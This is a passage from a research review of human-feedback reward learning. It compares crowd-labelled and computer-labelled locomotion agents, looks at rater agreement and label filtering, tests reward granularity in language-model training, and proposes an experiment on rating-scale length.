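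After the last round of feedback, the computer-trained agents had overtaken the crowd-trained ones, averaging 0.96 for standing, 0.91 for walking and 0.60 for running, against 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal.

The scoring favours the computer's labels, though, because the same hidden reward determines both those labels and the final score. People may have wanted something slightly different from what that reward measures. The agent that the crowd taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

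### Why agreement didn't improve the agents

Agreement between the workers rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. It was highest at about the time the agents trained on their feedback fell behind. Agreement probably rose because more pairs contained one clip that was obviously better, so the rise doesn't show that the workers had become better judges.

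Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether they could use agreement to select training data. They trained agents on 100 of the 173 usable pairs from the first round, choosing the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, or a random set.

| Pairs used for training | Running | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
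| 100 with the least agreement | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

On all three tasks, the pairs with the highest agreement did better than those with the lowest. They did clearly worse than a random selection on two of the tasks, and on the third, running, the difference from the random selection was within a standard deviation.

One likely reason is that the majority vote had already removed most of the errors. If 60% of workers favour the better clip, the majority of 50 workers is right about 90% of the time. Selecting for agreement then removes few wrong labels and mostly removes difficult pairs, and a reward model trained without them may not learn to judge them. The random set contained both easy and difficult pairs, which would explain why it beat both of the selected sets for standing and walking.

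Like the crowd panels that rated climate articles, the workers may also have agreed on a different standard from the one used for scoring.

These results don't show that noisy labels are harmless. Many projects collect only a few votes per pair, which leaves them with far more errors to remove but too few votes to tell a difficult pair from a careless rater. Accounting for raters' reliability did help in Huang and colleagues' experiments with language models, mostly by turning disputed pairs into ties, which they then dropped. That is almost the opposite of what helped in the Walker experiment, although that experiment used only one round of feedback and its highest and lowest sets shared 27 pairs.

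### Cleaner labels from a crowd

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the labels before training. About 100 workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning compared clips from tasks such as running, driving and playing Atari games. In a trial on a left-turn driving task, the researchers compared three ways of collecting labels: giving workers only a description of the task, adding five examples that experts had explained, and also discarding labels from workers who did badly on clips with known answers. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and with both, the labels matched the experts' 98% of the time.

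The main results don't include agents trained on the unfiltered labels, so we can't tell how much the extra accuracy improved behaviour. They compare agents trained on the crowd's labels with agents trained on error-free computer labels. On nine locomotion tasks, using the most reliable of three learning algorithms, their average scores were almost the same, at 73.3 and 73.7. On three driving tasks, agents trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the computer's labels and 70% for a carefully designed reward. Agents trained on the crowd's labels also did better on all five Atari games, though Yuan and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times.

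Labels that differ from those calculated perfectly from the reward can still train a good agent, as in Metcalf and colleagues' first round. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip as a whole, while adding up its rewards can favour short-sighted behaviour.

### Finer rewards for language models

Experiments with language models have varied how finely the reward is graded, with conflicting results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared an AI judge that answered true or false with one that gave scores from 0 to 10. Models trained on the scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the scores would occur about 23% of the time.

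Any advantage of finer scores could plausibly come from having fewer ties. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets "true". Scores from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings, and reduced the number of groups with identical rewards in seven.

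In *CoRPO* (2025), replacing scores from 0 to 10 with a four-point scale of −2, −1, 1 and 2 raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. The new scale also had negative values and no midpoint, so the improvement may not be due to having fewer points.

In a third experiment, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) tried two, four, six and eight reward levels between −1 and 1 for a model that operates computers. The number of levels made almost no difference, with average scores ranging from 64.8 to 65.2. These experiments show that a finer reward doesn't reliably help even when human raters aren't the problem, but they don't test whether people can use a longer scale.

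### The experiment that is still missing

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closer, because it trained language models on people's toxicity ratings, using five-point, three-point and two-point scales.

| Scale points | Effect on toxicity |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.242 |
| 3 | −0.225 |
| 2 | −0.198 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point scale did. The p-values for its advantages over the two shorter scales are almost identical (0.0140 and 0.0141), which is odd because one advantage is more than twice as large as the other. If the shorter scales were made by merging five-point ratings, the experiment measures only the effect of losing detail in the merge. People who rate on two points from the start might be more or less consistent than the merged ratings.

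Yu and colleagues' robot experiment gave different non-experts different scales and trained a model on each person's ratings, but it compared only two scale lengths, on a deliberately easy task. Even in 2025 or 2026, nobody seems to have assigned non-experts to several scale lengths, given every group the same amount of paid time, and compared the resulting agents. Existing data can't easily replace such an experiment. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), a study of how to combine people's answers, had to collect new data because popular datasets had too few raters and scales that were too coarse.

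Such an experiment would need many more raters than the test of two to eight classes, where one author was the only rater. A rough estimate can be made from Kharyal and colleagues' Hopper results. With White and colleagues' method, returns varied so much between raters that detecting a 20% difference between two scales would take at least 100 raters per scale. With the ranking method, about a dozen might be enough. The ranking method would also make the results easier to interpret, because if an agent did worse with eleven points than with five, the learning method would be less likely to be the cause.
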